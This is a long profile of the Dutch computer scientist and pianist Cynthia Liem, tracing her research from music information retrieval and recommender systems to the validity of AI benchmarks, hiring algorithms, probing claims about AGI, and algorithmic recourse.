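# Cynthia C. S. Liem: from music information retrieval to responsible AI at TU Delft

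## How did a pianist come to take a doctorate in computer science?

Cynthia C. S. Liem (born in The Hague in 1987) is a Dutch computer scientist and concert pianist, and an associate professor in the Multimedia Computing Group of Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). She works on trustworthy and responsible AI, which means building and using AI with attention to its errors, its effects on people and who is responsible for them. *Cynthia Liem*, her speaker biography for the privacy and data protection conference CPDP, lists two special interests within that field: helping people discover things they would not easily find, and checking whether data-driven decisions are valid. Both interests began in music, and questions she now asks about hiring software and library collections first came up in work on recordings of Chopin and Beethoven.

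### Two full-time studies

Liem calls her move into computer science "a happy accident" in *Reducing blind spots*, a July 2025 interview on ict-research.nl. At school she was preparing for the conservatoire, but people around her thought that music alone would waste her aptitude for the sciences, so she looked for a degree to do on the side. She considered medicine, but Dutch medical schools capped their intake and she did not want to take the place of somebody more set on becoming a doctor. At an orientation event for mathematics in Delft, she saw the computer science programme, Media and Knowledge Engineering, demonstrate an accessible interface for a medical application. She had never programmed anything. In *Pioneering AI for digital cultural heritage*, an interview for the Europeana Foundation (Liem and Evans, 2021), she gives the same account and adds that she came away thinking computer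 science could be useful to society and that she could possibly study it in parallel with the piano.

She started both degrees in 2004. Neither school had arrangements for students taking two degrees, so she drew up her own timetable every term. Some of her conservatoire teachers gave her private lessons in the evening, which left the day free for compulsory courses in Delft. According to the curriculum vitae in her doctoral thesis, *Multifaceted Approaches to Music Information Retrieval* (2015), she earned a BSc in 2007 and an MSc in 2009, both with honours, and a BMus in 2009 and an MMus in 2011, both in classical piano at the Royal Conservatoire in The Hague.

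As a computing student, Liem won a Lucent Global Science scholarship and a national prize for first-year results in 2005, then Google's Anita Borg scholarship in 2008. She also did research internships at Bell Labs Europe and Philips Research, and a software engineering internship at Google in London.

Her piano studies influenced where she went next. The conservatoire admits only some of its bachelor's graduates to the master's programme. It admitted her, so she had to spend her first years as a graduate computer scientist within reach of The Hague, which is next to Delft.

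### A field that suited both trainings

Music information retrieval develops methods to describe, search, compare and recommend digital music. Liem discovered the field in 2007 through press coverage of Rainer Typke's thesis defence. Typke's colleague Frans Wiering welcomed her to the symposium held around the defence, although she was still a bachelor's student. The field was young and had had its own international symposium only since 2000. She also had a practical reason to care about it because, according to Liem and Evans, she had trouble finding the scores and recordings she needed when she researched repertoire online.

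Part of that trouble comes from how music services label recordings. Most file a track under artist, title and album, which works for a pop song. But a classical work has a composer, often several movements, and performers who recorded it much later. For Georg Solti's 1973 recording of Beethoven's *Eroica* symphony with the Chicago Symphony Orchestra, which Liem later analysed, the artist field could hold Beethoven, Solti or the orchestra, and the title field has to hold the remaining details.

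Classical works also exist in dozens of recordings. Liem told ict-research.nl that these look like near-duplicates to a pop listener, who needs only one. A musician studying the piece wants all of them, because they differ in ways that matter. Liem's earlier Delft thesis, *Towards better understanding of cover song retrieval*, deals with the preceding step of finding the different performances of one work in a collection from the sound alone. She took several existing systems apart, recombined their modules and ran each combination on datasets she had built, each posing one known kind of difficulty, so she could see which design choices affected the results.

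A recommender system is software that picks items to show a user, usually by learning from what users chose before. On her Delft staff page, *Cynthia Liem*, Liem objects that such systems mostly replicate "earlier evidenced consumption success", which does little for somebody who wants to develop a new interest, or for a digitised recording that hardly anyone knows about. A system that learns only from listening histories has no data on a piece nobody has played, and it favours what is already popular. Software that analyses the sound itself can suggest the unplayed piece, and its suggestions are more varied. But recommenders built on listening histories have matched or beaten it in tests, so a company that chooses by test scores has little reason to switch.

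The labels are a problem too. Programs that sort music by mood learn from examples that people have labelled, and researchers treat those labels as the correct answers, or "ground truth", when they train or test a model. Liem's usual example is that a piece in a major key need not be happy, yet many automatic classifiers learn from annotations that link major keys with happiness. A classifier could reproduce such labels without error and still be bad at recognising happy music. It would have high accuracy but low validity, which is the degree to which a measurement or prediction captures what it is meant to capture. In a 2011 paper that became the first chapter of her thesis, Liem and four colleagues went further, arguing that music often has no universal and objective ground truth, and that the best available substitute is something that several people have somehow agreed on. Her later research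 on AI addresses the same problem outside music.

### Google's money and industry's incentives

When Liem wanted to do a doctorate on all this, Delft had no interest in the field, and she found it almost impossible to raise money in the cultural sector. In 2010 she became the first holder of Google's European Doctoral Fellowship in Multimedia, which she could spend on a topic of her choice. She writes in the acknowledgements that the thesis would not have existed without it. The fellowship also brought her into contact with Douglas Eck's team at Google, and in 2011, 2013 and 2014 she worked as a software engineering intern on Google Play Music in Mountain View, California. Google was closely involved in the thesis, even though she was free to choose the topic. Eck co-wrote the 2011 paper, a Google UK employee sat on the examining committee, and one part of the thesis answers a challenge that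 Google had set.

In her 2015 acknowledgements, Liem writes that her internships completely changed her view of industry and Silicon Valley for the better. In 2025 she told ict-research.nl that industry clearly had the infrastructure to make information widely accessible but few incentives to look at its blind spots, so she chose to do complementary research in a not-for-profit setting. These views are compatible, since a person can admire industry's engineering and still notice the work it has little incentive to do.

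The thesis contains some evidence on the incentives. In its second chapter, Liem and seven co-authors report on a meeting of invited experts at MIDEM, a music industry trade fair in Cannes, in January 2011. Oscar Celma, then at the music data company Gracenote, said that many services cared mainly about profits from the top artists, and that even the best recommendation technology would be very hard to sell. Rhett Ryder of the recommendation service TheFilter.com said that it had put little-known music into its playlists and that listeners readily accepted it. Others at the meeting doubted that there was much demand, and Celma thought 90% of people were not very selective about music. These are the opinions of a small group, some with products to sell, but they support Liem's point about incentives more than they support any claim that listeners refuse unfamiliar music.

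Chance also helped her decide. She told Liem and Evans that she was weighing Silicon Valley against academia when a staff position opened in Delft and a national career programme selected the Magma Duo, her duo with the violinist Emmy Storms. She took the Delft post in April 2014, before finishing her thesis.

### The thesis

Liem defended her 176-page doctoral thesis, *Multifaceted Approaches to Music Information Retrieval*, on 26 November 2015. Her supervisor, the Delft professor Alan Hanjalic, co-wrote seven of the eight papers that make up its chapters.

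The thesis starts from the composer Milton Babbitt's distinction between music as notation, as physical sound and as what a listener hears, none of which contains the whole of it. Researchers had mostly equated recorded music with the audio signal and looked for properties that hold across a whole collection. Liem argues that digital music will reach its full potential only if methods also draw on scores, text and images, on the settings in which people use music, and on the fact that performers and listeners can differ without anyone being wrong. Dutch doctoral candidates defend a sheet of propositions along with the thesis, and her first calls ambiguity of interpretation "an asset for search engine scenarios", where others would try to factor it out. She told the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2016) that the work came out of her own dissatisfaction with digital services that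 could not take interpretation into account.

#### Where pianists disagree

In one study, Liem, Hanjalic and Craig Stuart Sapp looked for the moments at which pianists differ most in their timing. They assumed that pianists must have a reason to differ, and that these moments therefore matter musically. They used between 51 and 94 recordings of each of five Chopin mazurkas.

The method needs no human labelling. For every recording, a program computes about twenty times a second how the sound is spread over the twelve notes of the octave. The authors then pick one recording as the reference and align all the others with it, stretching and squeezing each until its harmonies match. The result for pianist $i$ is a function $w_i(t)$: the moment in that pianist's recording that corresponds to moment $t$ in the reference. If the pianist plays everything 10% slower than the reference, $w_i$ is a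 straight line, and there is nothing individual about the timing. So the authors take the second derivative, which is zero on a straight line and departs from zero where the pianist speeds up or holds back relative to the reference. The disagreement at moment $t$ is the standard deviation of these values over all the pianists:

$$\sigma(t) = \mathrm{sd}_i\,\big[\,w_i''(t)\,\big]$$

Smoothed over about a second, the curve rises and falls with the musical phrases. In the opening of the mazurka op. 68 no. 3, it follows the division of an eight-bar phrase into two, two and four bars. In the opening phrase of op. 17 no. 4, it peaks at an ornament that Chopin marked *delicatissimo*. The most interesting case is a passage in op. 30 no. 2 where the same two-bar figure appears eight times, almost unchanged in the score. Pianists vary the repetitions, and their disagreement was largest at the start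 of the second group of four, which could not be predicted from the score.

It is harder to say how far to trust this. In a follow-up, Liem and Hanjalic analysed the sound in windows half as long, and for the same passage they named the first, third and eighth repeats as the most individual. They also tried entropy in place of the standard deviation. The two measures correlated at about 0.9, but both rest on the same alignments, so their agreement does not show that either one measures artistic freedom. The choice of reference recording also changed the curve, and in one mazurka the highest value coincided with a hiss on a transfer from a 1931 disc. Liem and Hanjalic acknowledge that they had no ground truth to check the results against. They could show statistically that the curves were not random noise, but otherwise relied on musical judgement.

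#### Matching music to stories

For another study, Liem, Hanjalic and Martha Larson did find a way to test interpretation against other people. In 2012, Google had challenged researchers to suggest soundtracks for home videos automatically. Liem responded with MuseSync, a prototype that lets users describe the story they have in mind without needing musical vocabulary. It looks for films with similar plots, collects the tags that listeners have given to songs from those films, and uses the tags to choose from about a thousand royalty-free tracks. This works only if people broadly agree on what kind of story a piece of music suggests.

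To find out, the researchers asked volunteers to listen to a fragment, imagine they were film directors with an unlimited budget, and describe the scene it would accompany. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw each description with three fragments, the one that had prompted it and two random ones, and ranked the fragments by how well they fitted. Each of the 54 original fragments received nine rankings, for a total of 486. The workers put the original fragment first in 75.1% of the rankings, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, and last in 9.05%.

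The result is clear, but this was an easy version of the task because random alternatives will often be obviously wrong. The paper proposes repeating it with more deliberately chosen alternatives. Also, only 35 people did the rankings, and a few of them did most. Still, the descriptions were free text, with no fixed list of moods or genres, and strangers could usually pick out the music from them.

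The same descriptions gave Liem some evidence on major and minor keys. Listeners found three quiet pieces in a major key positive or very positive, yet the scenes they wrote for them were mixed. In one, a father dies slowly after a perfect time with his son. Two piano pieces in a minor key were meant by their composer for the villain and the heroine tied to the railway tracks in a silent film, but listeners heard slapstick and children playing hide and seek. Five pieces are only anecdotal evidence, and the paper presents them that way. But a classifier would label those two piano pieces as menacing if it were trained on the composer's labels and as comic if it were trained on the listeners'.

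## What did Liem work on at Delft after her doctorate, and with whom?

Liem chose Delft over Silicon Valley in 2014 and has worked in its Multimedia Computing Group ever since. She was an assistant professor when ACM interviewed her in October 2016, and Liem and Evans still gave her that title in April 2021. A profile on the website Alice & Eve, with references accessed on 30 December 2021, lists her as an associate professor, so she was probably promoted between April and December 2021. Liem also used the title of associate professor in November 2023, in *Working as intended*, the notice for a lecture in Eindhoven.

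### Music at a multimedia conference

She began trying to bring other researchers to music before she had the job. In 2011, as a doctoral student, she started MIRUM, a workshop on music information retrieval at ACM Multimedia, a conference where music had received little attention. She argued that music is itself multimedia, because a pianist turns a written score into sound and some of the audience comes to watch the performance.

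She organised the workshop again in 2012. According to SIGMM Records' *An Interview with Cynthia Liem* (2014), the workshop led to a separate area for music and audio in the main conference of 2013, which she co-chaired. In 2016 the conference chose her for its Rising Stars symposium, where she planned to speak about lessons from the concert stage, many of them from a project that had just ended.

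### PHENICX and the people who stay away from concerts

PHENICX (2013 to 2016) used digital technology to make symphonic concerts richer for regular concertgoers and more inviting to everyone else. The European Commission funded it under its Seventh Framework Programme. Emilia Gómez of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona coordinated the seven partners. The other academic partners were Delft, Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Royal Concertgebouw Orchestra, the Amsterdam company Video Dock and the Catalan music college ESMUC handled music and production.

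Liem wrote a significant part of the proposal, which the partners rushed to finish in three weeks. She then led a work package and coordinated publicity. Her training in both music and engineering was useful because the orchestra had never been in a large academic technology project, and the musicians and engineers needed someone to help them understand each other.

A symphony orchestra can have 130 people playing at once, and a newcomer may not know what to listen for. The researchers therefore developed software to match a recording to its score moment by moment, to pick out the melody, and to separate the sound into instruments. Universitat Pompeu Fabra lists these among its own contributions. The NEM Initiative reports that the project led to a synchronised score in RCO Editions, the orchestra's app. Visitors to the Santa Mònica arts centre could also try some of the work, playing conductor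 and directing an orchestra with gestures.

The work with audiences affected Liem's own thinking more. In the first year, the partners ran many focus groups to check their ideas. When asked why they went to concerts, people often said that the hall shut out the rest of the world and let the music sweep them away. Liem told SIGMM Records that she had totally forgotten this, probably because a concert hall is partly a workplace for her. The answer was also awkward for PHENICX, a project about adding information to concerts, although much of its material was meant for people preparing beforehand or listening again at home.

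She also took part in user studies with people ranging from complete outsiders to seasoned lovers of classical music. Liem came to think that contemporary classical music may be a more accessible introduction than a famous piece by Mozart or Beethoven, though many people assume the opposite. She told ACM that a contemporary sound is closer to what many outsiders already know, while the old favourites can seem foreign to them. She gave no figures, so this is best read as her interpretation of the studies.

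She and Storms tried the idea out with the Magma Duo. The duo had won first prize at the competition A Feast of Duos in Sion, Switzerland, in August 2014, and had toured the Netherlands through the 2014–2015 Dutch Classical Talent programme. They began to treat contemporary music as an entry point for new audiences, spent a lot of time on personal contact with listeners, and sometimes added theatrical techniques. Because they worked on repertoire and presentation at the same time, their concerts cannot show which one won people over. But presentation became central to how Liem thinks about recommending unfamiliar music.

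### TROMPA and the old newspapers

Gómez explains in *Towards Richer Online Music Public-domain Archives* that the enrichment in PHENICX did not scale because good digital music data were scarce, software made too many mistakes on classical music, and experts were expensive to hire for corrections. Other users also could not access what the experts produced.

The follow-up project, TROMPA, tried to solve this with help from people who already cared about the music. It started in May 2018, again under Gómez, with money from the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. Its second reporting period ran to April 2021, according to CORDIS's *Towards Richer Online Music Public-domain Archives*. Delft, the Concertgebouw Orchestra and Video Dock took part again. New partners included Goldsmiths in London, the music university MDW in Vienna and Muziekweb, the Dutch music library in Rotterdam.

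In *Still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2019), Liem contrasts two ways of enriching an archive. In the usual one, material goes from the archive to a paid annotator, then through software, and ends in a single application. In TROMPA's design, choir singers, instrumentalists, scholars, enthusiasts and the archives themselves each get an application that suits them, and their annotations go back into the shared data. A pianist who corrects a wrong note in a score while practising would improve it for the next scholar who opens it. The project also built a knowledge graph, a network of linked records that connects composers, performers and works across several digital music libraries. Weigl, Crawford and six colleagues, including Liem, describe it in *FAIR interconnection and enrichment of public-domain music resources on the Web* (2021).

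From July to December 2018 she was also researcher-in-residence at the National Library of the Netherlands (KB), which had digitised over 12 million newspaper pages from 1618 to 1995. Her proposal, "Back in the Summer of 1869", was to find references to music in these pages and link them to recordings in Muziekweb's catalogue, so that a reader who found an 1869 concert programme could listen to the pieces on it.

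*Music in newspapers* (Liem, 2018) gives a first estimate of how much material about music the newspapers contain. Liem searched them for the names of 21,791 people whom Muziekweb credits with at least one composition. After she removed ambiguous names such as Baden Powell and Martin Luther, the conductor Willem Mengelberg came first with 34,332 articles, ahead of Richard Strauss with 21,506 and Richard Wagner with 18,975. Mengelberg was in the papers as a performer, so these counts do not measure interest in people's compositions. The collection also has many newspapers from the first half of the twentieth century, when he was active.

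Older newspapers are harder to search. The software that turned the scans into text misread the composer Dussek's name as "Dusfek" in an 1815 advertisement for new sheet music, so an exact search for the name misses it. Advertisers also described works loosely, often without an opus number, and mixed Dutch with French, German and Italian. The paper, which Liem presented in September, halfway through the residency, describes the problem but does not yet offer a finished set of links. Even so, the newspapers already showed how much reputations change. Charles Gounod's opera *Le Tribut de Zamora* was a frequent topic in its day and is now forgotten, whereas Dutch interest in Bach only really grew in the twentieth century.

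During these years, Liem worked on a smaller project about how to assess the well-being of musicians, which is also a problem of validity. She lists it on her staff page as an NWO-KIEM project (NWO is the Dutch Research Council) but gives no dates, partners or results.

### Recommendations that broaden

In July 2018, NWO awarded Liem a Veni, a three-year grant for researchers who recently finished a doctorate. TU Delft's announcement (2018) describes recommendation algorithms that would filter a collection as a curator does and gradually broaden what a user explores. Liem calls this perspective-broadening.

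A small table of ratings from her 2019 slides helps explain the problem. The version here has an extra column for a piece that nobody has rated.

| | Piece A | Piece B | Piece C | Piece D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| User 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Alice | 4 | 4 | ? | – |

A system that compares users finds that Alice's ratings match User 2's, so it predicts that she will give C five stars and recommends it. If she plays C, that play counts as further evidence that people like Alice want C. The system has no ratings from which to predict her rating of D, so it leaves D out. D then gets no plays, and the system still can't make a prediction the next month. Alice might have liked D best, but the data cannot show it. Liem asks whether we want to treat people as "digital twins" in this way, and would like systems to act as "developmental curators".

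Suppose D is *Le Tribut de Zamora*. On her staff page, Liem says the solution lies in presentation, context and comparison with "known standards". A recommender built on those lines could use the newspaper research to tell Alice that the opera was much discussed in its time, and could explain how it differs from a Gounod opera she already knows. Other researchers have since tested something similar. *Let me introduce you* examines whether introductions can interest people in songs outside their usual taste, and attributes their effect partly to listeners becoming absorbed in a story.

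In TU Delft's December 2016 interview *Bursting filter bubbles*, Liem also says that people respond most to things at the edge of their comfort zone, which are familiar enough to follow but still surprise them. She gives the example of a system that introduces a heavy metal fan to jazz through characteristics the fan already likes in metal.

How much recommenders narrow people's tastes in practice is less certain. Savvina Daniil, whose doctorate Liem co-supervised, studied recommenders' bias towards popular items. In *Bias in book recommendation*, Daniil (2026) found a strong bias in Booklens, the system that Danish public libraries use, and changing the settings reduced it without removing it. But when she repeated three well-known studies of this bias, the results depended heavily on the data, the algorithm and above all the method of evaluation. A bias towards popular items does not prove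 that anyone's taste has narrowed, and the evidence for such narrowing remains mixed.

### How to tell whether it works

Clicks are the usual measure of a recommender's success, but a poor one for this purpose. Counting every click as interest would make clickbait the most relevant content. A click on a jazz track does not show whether the metal fan will want more jazz in a month. Old listening data are also of limited use because they contain no reactions to recommendations the system never made. Liem told TU Delft that she would need new criteria for success, longer observation and access to live systems.

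People also differ in how much novelty they want. Dingjan (2020) worked on this with Muziekweb in *Exploring Exploration in Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis that Liem supervised during the Veni years. His recommender adjusted both where it placed unfamiliar albums on the page and how adventurous they were, based on the user's willingness to explore and knowledge of the genres. He reports that both adjustments were effective in an experiment with 43 Muziekweb users.

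Another approach is to rely less on listening history. Manolios, Jonker and Liem (2023), in *Registered Report*, propose using personal values, such as independence or concern for others, on the grounds that these represent who a person wants to be. They planned to ask 600 people how strongly particular values go with particular features of music. A recommender could only use links that most people agree on, so the researchers would look at the spread of the answers as well as the average.

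A later study with the Amsterdam music video company XITE gives the clearest numbers. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose 20 songs they enjoyed and one unfamiliar genre they wanted to get to know. Each participant then received six batches of 20 songs. One group got songs from the new genre immediately. A second group moved towards it gradually through chains of similar songs that began near their own favourites. The third group did the same, but the system used their likes and dislikes to choose between chains.

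For each chain, the system keeps a running estimate of how much the user will enjoy it, in the form of a beta distribution with two parameters, $\alpha$ for likes and $\beta$ for dislikes. Both start at 1, which gives an expected value of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{1}{2}$$

A like adds 1 to $\alpha$ for the chain the song came from, which raises that chain's expected value to 2/3. It also adds a smaller amount to chains with similar songs at that step. With a similarity of 0.8, their expected value becomes 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. The system draws a random number from each chain's distribution and recommends songs from the 20 chains with the highest draws, so it often picks promising chains but sometimes picks uncertain ones.

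Of the 30 people who began, 21 finished. Those who moved in small steps, with or without feedback, liked 34% of the songs they heard from the new genre, compared with 12% in the group that went straight to it. At the end they rated their affinity for the genre 4.87 on a seven-point scale, while the other group rated it 1.94. Feedback also seemed to raise the share of liked songs, from 28% to 40%, but with eight and seven people in those two groups the difference was not statistically significant.

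The advantage of small steps is large for such a small study, and easier songs at the start don't fully explain it, because the 34% includes only songs from the new genre. However, some participants worked for the video company, and all had chosen a genre they wanted to explore, so they were more willing than the average listener. The experiment also lasted at most two weeks and measured how people felt about the genre while the system was still guiding them, so it didn't answer Liem's original question of whether a new taste lasts.

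## How did Liem's research move from music to responsible AI?

Liem's broader question is whether we are measuring and predicting what we intend to, for example whether a click shows a new taste. According to TU Delft's *Validation and validity in multimedia information systems*, a description of her research line, this problem often arises in music because a song's success depends on how people hear it and it is hard to say what to measure. Liem borrows from metrology (the science of measurement), software testing, and psychometrics (the branch of psychology that examines how well tests and questionnaires work).

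Psychologists use psychometrics to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence and personality. A test is reliable if it gives consistent scores with little random error, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A mood classifier that labels every piece in a major key happy is reliable but not valid.

### Testing the answer key

In software testing, the oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. A developer can write it independently of the program. In machine learning, the ground truth usually serves as the oracle, but it also trains the model, so a mistake in the labels can affect both the model and the test that should catch the mistake. In *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (2020), Liem and Annibale Panichella, a software engineering researcher at Delft, looked for ways to test the oracle itself. They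 adapted a method from his field, which is to give several programs the same input and see where they disagree.

Liem and Panichella applied it to ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. Its 2012 competition version, a standard benchmark in computer vision, gives each photograph one of a thousand labels. They ran four well-known vision models on 50,000 of these images. Each model's five best guesses included the official label more than 90% of the time. Because the models are this accurate, a label that all four miss may be wrong.

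Their first heuristic measures how sure a model is. For each image, the model gives every class $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the Shannon entropy of these probabilities is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If a model puts all its probability on "baseball", the entropy is 0. If it gives "laptop" 0.75 and "notebook" 0.25, the entropy is $0.75\times 0.415+0.25\times 2\approx 0.81$. An even spread over all thousand classes would give almost 10. When every model misses the label, high entropy may mean that the picture shows nothing clearly recognisable, while low entropy and agreement on another answer may mean that it shows something more prominent than the labelled object.

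The second heuristic uses the meanings of the labels. Liem and Panichella looked up all thousand labels in WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. They found eleven pairs of synonyms, six pairs of homonyms (such as the bird and the machine called "crane") and two pairs in which one thing is part of another. The synonyms include laptop and notebook, but some pairs are far-fetched, such as corn and acorn, so a person still has to check the results.

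For 2,269 images, or 4.5%, none of the four models had the official label among its five guesses. One of these images was labelled "kneepad", but the standard cropping had left only a white patch. For another, labelled "bucket", all four models predicted "baseball" with a probability of 1.0. The most common "mistake" across the whole set was answering "notebook" for a "laptop" image, which happened in 114 of 200 cases (50 images, each classified by four models).

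Liem and Panichella did not count how many of the 2,269 misses were due to wrong labels. Their models are less independent than four human experts would be, because they come from two families of networks and were trained on the same data. Agreement among them is a reason to check an image, but it doesn't prove the label wrong.

Their criticism of the benchmark does not depend on that count. The scoring penalizes a model equally for mistaking a miniature poodle for a standard poodle and for mistaking it for a beer bottle. A model could give "triceratops" a probability of 0.99 on every image and still get a perfect top-five score, as long as the right label was among its next four guesses. Liem and Panichella conclude that, for uses such as self-driving cars, a system whose first guess always matched these labels should not exist, because it would treat ambiguous pictures as unambiguous.

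### What is a good prediction of a good employee?

Liem had already taken up the screening of job applicants two years earlier. This case is harder than ImageNet, where anyone can check a label by looking at the picture, because nobody can see how well an applicant will work. *Psychology Meets Machine Learning* (Liem, Langer and colleagues, 2018) compares how psychologists and computer scientists would screen applicants. The chapter came out of a collaboration on big data in psychological assessment, and its seven authors included Andrew Demetriou from Liem's group and psychologists from Rotterdam and Saarbrücken.

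Psychology and machine learning both use a function $f$ to predict an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$. A psychologist chooses a few inputs based on theory, such as an IQ score and a personality questionnaire, and usually fits a linear regression. The result is a statement about the inputs, for example that conscientiousness predicts a recruiter's rating and neuroticism does not. A machine learning researcher might start from the pixels of a portrait photograph, try several kinds of function, and report that a neural network has an average error of 0.3 on new cases, compared with 0.4 for linear regression. The psychologist considers a prediction good if the measures are valid and the relation makes sense, while the machine learning researcher only requires a low error on unseen data.

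Machine learning researchers hardly ever question $y$, but psychologists do, and they call the issue criterion validity. Employers often use supervisors' ratings to measure job performance because these are easy to get. Suppose a supervisor likes employees who chat about football and rates them higher. An algorithm trained on those ratings will tend to select football fans. Its error on new cases could still be very low if the same supervisor rated those employees too.

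Liem and one of the co-authors, Achmadnoer Sukma Wicaksana, also built a screening system for a 2017 competition. The organisers supplied 10,000 fifteen-second YouTube clips of people talking to a camera. Paid online workers had compared the clips in pairs, saying which speaker seemed, for example, more organised or friendlier, and which they would rather interview. The organisers converted these choices into scores between 0 and 1.

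The Delft system used features that a recruiter could understand, such as facial movements, tone of voice and word count, and combined them with linear regression. The final version had an average error of 0.105 on the interview score, compared with 0.080 for the most accurate entry, which used thousands of features. Sukma Wicaksana and Liem gave up little accuracy for a system that could produce written explanations of its scores.

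The problem is again with $y$, which here was strangers' first impressions of a speaker, collected with a single question per personality trait. A recruiter might read in a report that a speaker used 47 words, which put them at the 62nd percentile, and that a higher word count usually raises the score. This accurately describes how the model works, but it doesn't justify hiring the speaker. Liem and colleagues themselves ask what the scores indicate. According to the 2024 review *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, organisational researchers have begun to examine machine learning tools for hiring from psychometric perspectives.

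### Maps, birds and claims about AGI

The same doubt applies to research on what language models have learned. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave models, including Llama-2, the names of places and fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. The probes worked, and the claim that language models had learned literal maps of the world went viral.

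In *Position* (2024), Patrick Altmeyer, Demetriou, Antony Bartlett and Liem responded by urging researchers to stop making unscientific claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can handle the range of tasks humans can. All four worked on the idea, Altmeyer did the programming and analysis, and Liem supervised.

In their first experiment, the authors gave a small neural network 500 inputs for each of 4,217 places. Of these, 490 were random numbers. The other ten included noisy coordinates, which they made by averaging the true value with a small random number. Buenos Aires has a longitude of about −58, so if the random number were 4, the network would receive −27. The network had a hidden layer of 400 units with random weights, and they never trained it.

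They then fitted a probe to the activations for 3,374 of the places. With the activations in a matrix $Z$ and the true coordinates in $C$, ridge regression chooses the weights $W$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\lVert C-ZW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The solution is

$$W=(Z^\top Z+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top C$$

Multiplying the activations for the other 843 places by $W$ gives their predicted coordinates. When plotted, the coordinates form a rough map of the world, although only the probe has learned anything.

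The second experiment used FOMC-RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had trained to sort statements by the US Federal Reserve into "hawkish" (in favour of high interest rates), "dovish" and neutral. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes that predicted inflation from the model's activations about as well as a simple forecast from past values. They then tested the best probe on about ten sentences on each of four topics: rising prices, falling prices, growing numbers of hawks (the birds) and shrinking numbers of doves. The probe predicted higher inflation for rising prices and lower inflation for falling prices, as it should. It also predicted higher inflation for more hawks and lower inflation for fewer doves, though somewhat less strongly.

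The authors don't claim statistical significance for so few sentences. About half the sentences came from ChatGPT, and the authors picked these after ranking the candidates by the probe's predictions. This is a reasonable way to find counterexamples, but it doesn't show how often the probe is wrong. The bird sentences also borrow central bankers' phrasing, and "hawks" and "doves" are hardly neutral words for this model.

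The two experiments show that a successful probe is weak evidence of understanding, but not that language models lack understanding. The untrained network received lightly disguised coordinates in its inputs, whereas Llama-2 received names, so it must have learned in training which location goes with each name. In the bird experiment, the probe may have picked up a general signal for "rising", and the model may still represent prices and birds separately elsewhere.

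Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, can answer this kind of criticism well by changing a model's activations and seeing what it does. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. They found the state of the board in the model's activations, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This shows that the model uses the information, while a probe alone shows only that it is present. Altmeyer and colleagues would probably not object, since they list the Othello study among work free of grandiose conclusions and say they are criticising the use of such methods to support claims about AGI.

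Their remark about mathematics is less convincing now. In 2024 they wrote that AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for solving geometry problems, was still far from AGI, partly because Euclidean geometry is a closed system in which logic programs had proved theorems decades earlier. AI has since solved open problems in other areas of mathematics, which that argument does not cover. Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and there is still no agreed one.

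The paper's advice on method does not depend on that verdict. It recommends that researchers state what result would count against their claim and treat AGI as the hypothesis that needs proof. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) build on this advice in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* by arguing that vague talk of AGI worsens existing problems with bad science.

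Altmeyer and colleagues also take up Liem and Demetriou's 2023 proposal to treat scientific insights that matter to society as open-source software. In open-source projects, people get credit for small contributions and for reviewing other people's code, and contributions often have to pass tests before being accepted. A bug report is also a useful result, and a failed replication could count as a contribution in the same way.

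### Advice for people refused a loan

Liem's other work with Altmeyer concerns counterfactual explanations, which say what would have to change in an input for a model to decide otherwise. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that saving 10% of their income instead of 8% would have got them the loan. Advice of this kind is called algorithmic recourse. To find it, a program starts from the applicant's data and looks for an altered version $x'$ that solves

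$$\min_{x'}\;\mathrm{loss}\big(M(x'),y^+\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{cost}(x')$$

Here $M$ is the bank's model and $y^+$ is the decision the applicant wants. The first term falls as the model's output moves towards approval, and the second keeps the changes small.

In *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues asked what happens if many people follow such advice. In each of 50 simulated rounds, they moved 5% of the people still in the rejected group to their counterfactual positions and trained the model further on the changed data. By the end, about 92% of the group had moved. They tested five methods of generating the advice on four artificial datasets and three real ones, two of them about credit.

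Both the data and the model shifted, and the model often became substantially worse at classifying people outside its training data. Advice that requires the smallest change moves applicants just over the line between rejection and approval. Retraining can then move the line further into the rejected group, so the next applicants need to change even less. In a simplified example, the bank ends up lending to more people who are less likely to repay. The researchers suggest including the harm to others in the formula above and report several ways to reduce the shifts.

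The simulation had a closed population, whereas a real bank would see new applicants and could check who repaid. Few banks would advise nearly everyone they reject. The study therefore identifies a risk but does not estimate its size at any bank. Later papers on recourse cite it, including *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) and *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026).

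Most researchers try to improve the program that searches for advice. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, change the model instead. While the model is learning, they repeatedly generate counterfactuals for it and compare each finished one, $x'$, with a real example $x^+$ from the target class, such as somebody who repaid a loan. If $s(x)$ is the model's score for that class, they add this term to the quantity that training minimises:

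$$s(x')-s(x^+)$$

If the model gives the invented applicant a score of 5 and the real one a score of 3, the term is 2, and training reduces it by lowering the first score and raising the second. Gradually, changes that make an applicant look unlike anyone who repaid stop raising the score. The method also reuses unfinished counterfactuals that differ only slightly from the original, training the model to keep its original answer for them. For a feature people cannot change, such as age, the method sets the real example's value equal to the counterfactual's, which pushes the model to rely on other features.

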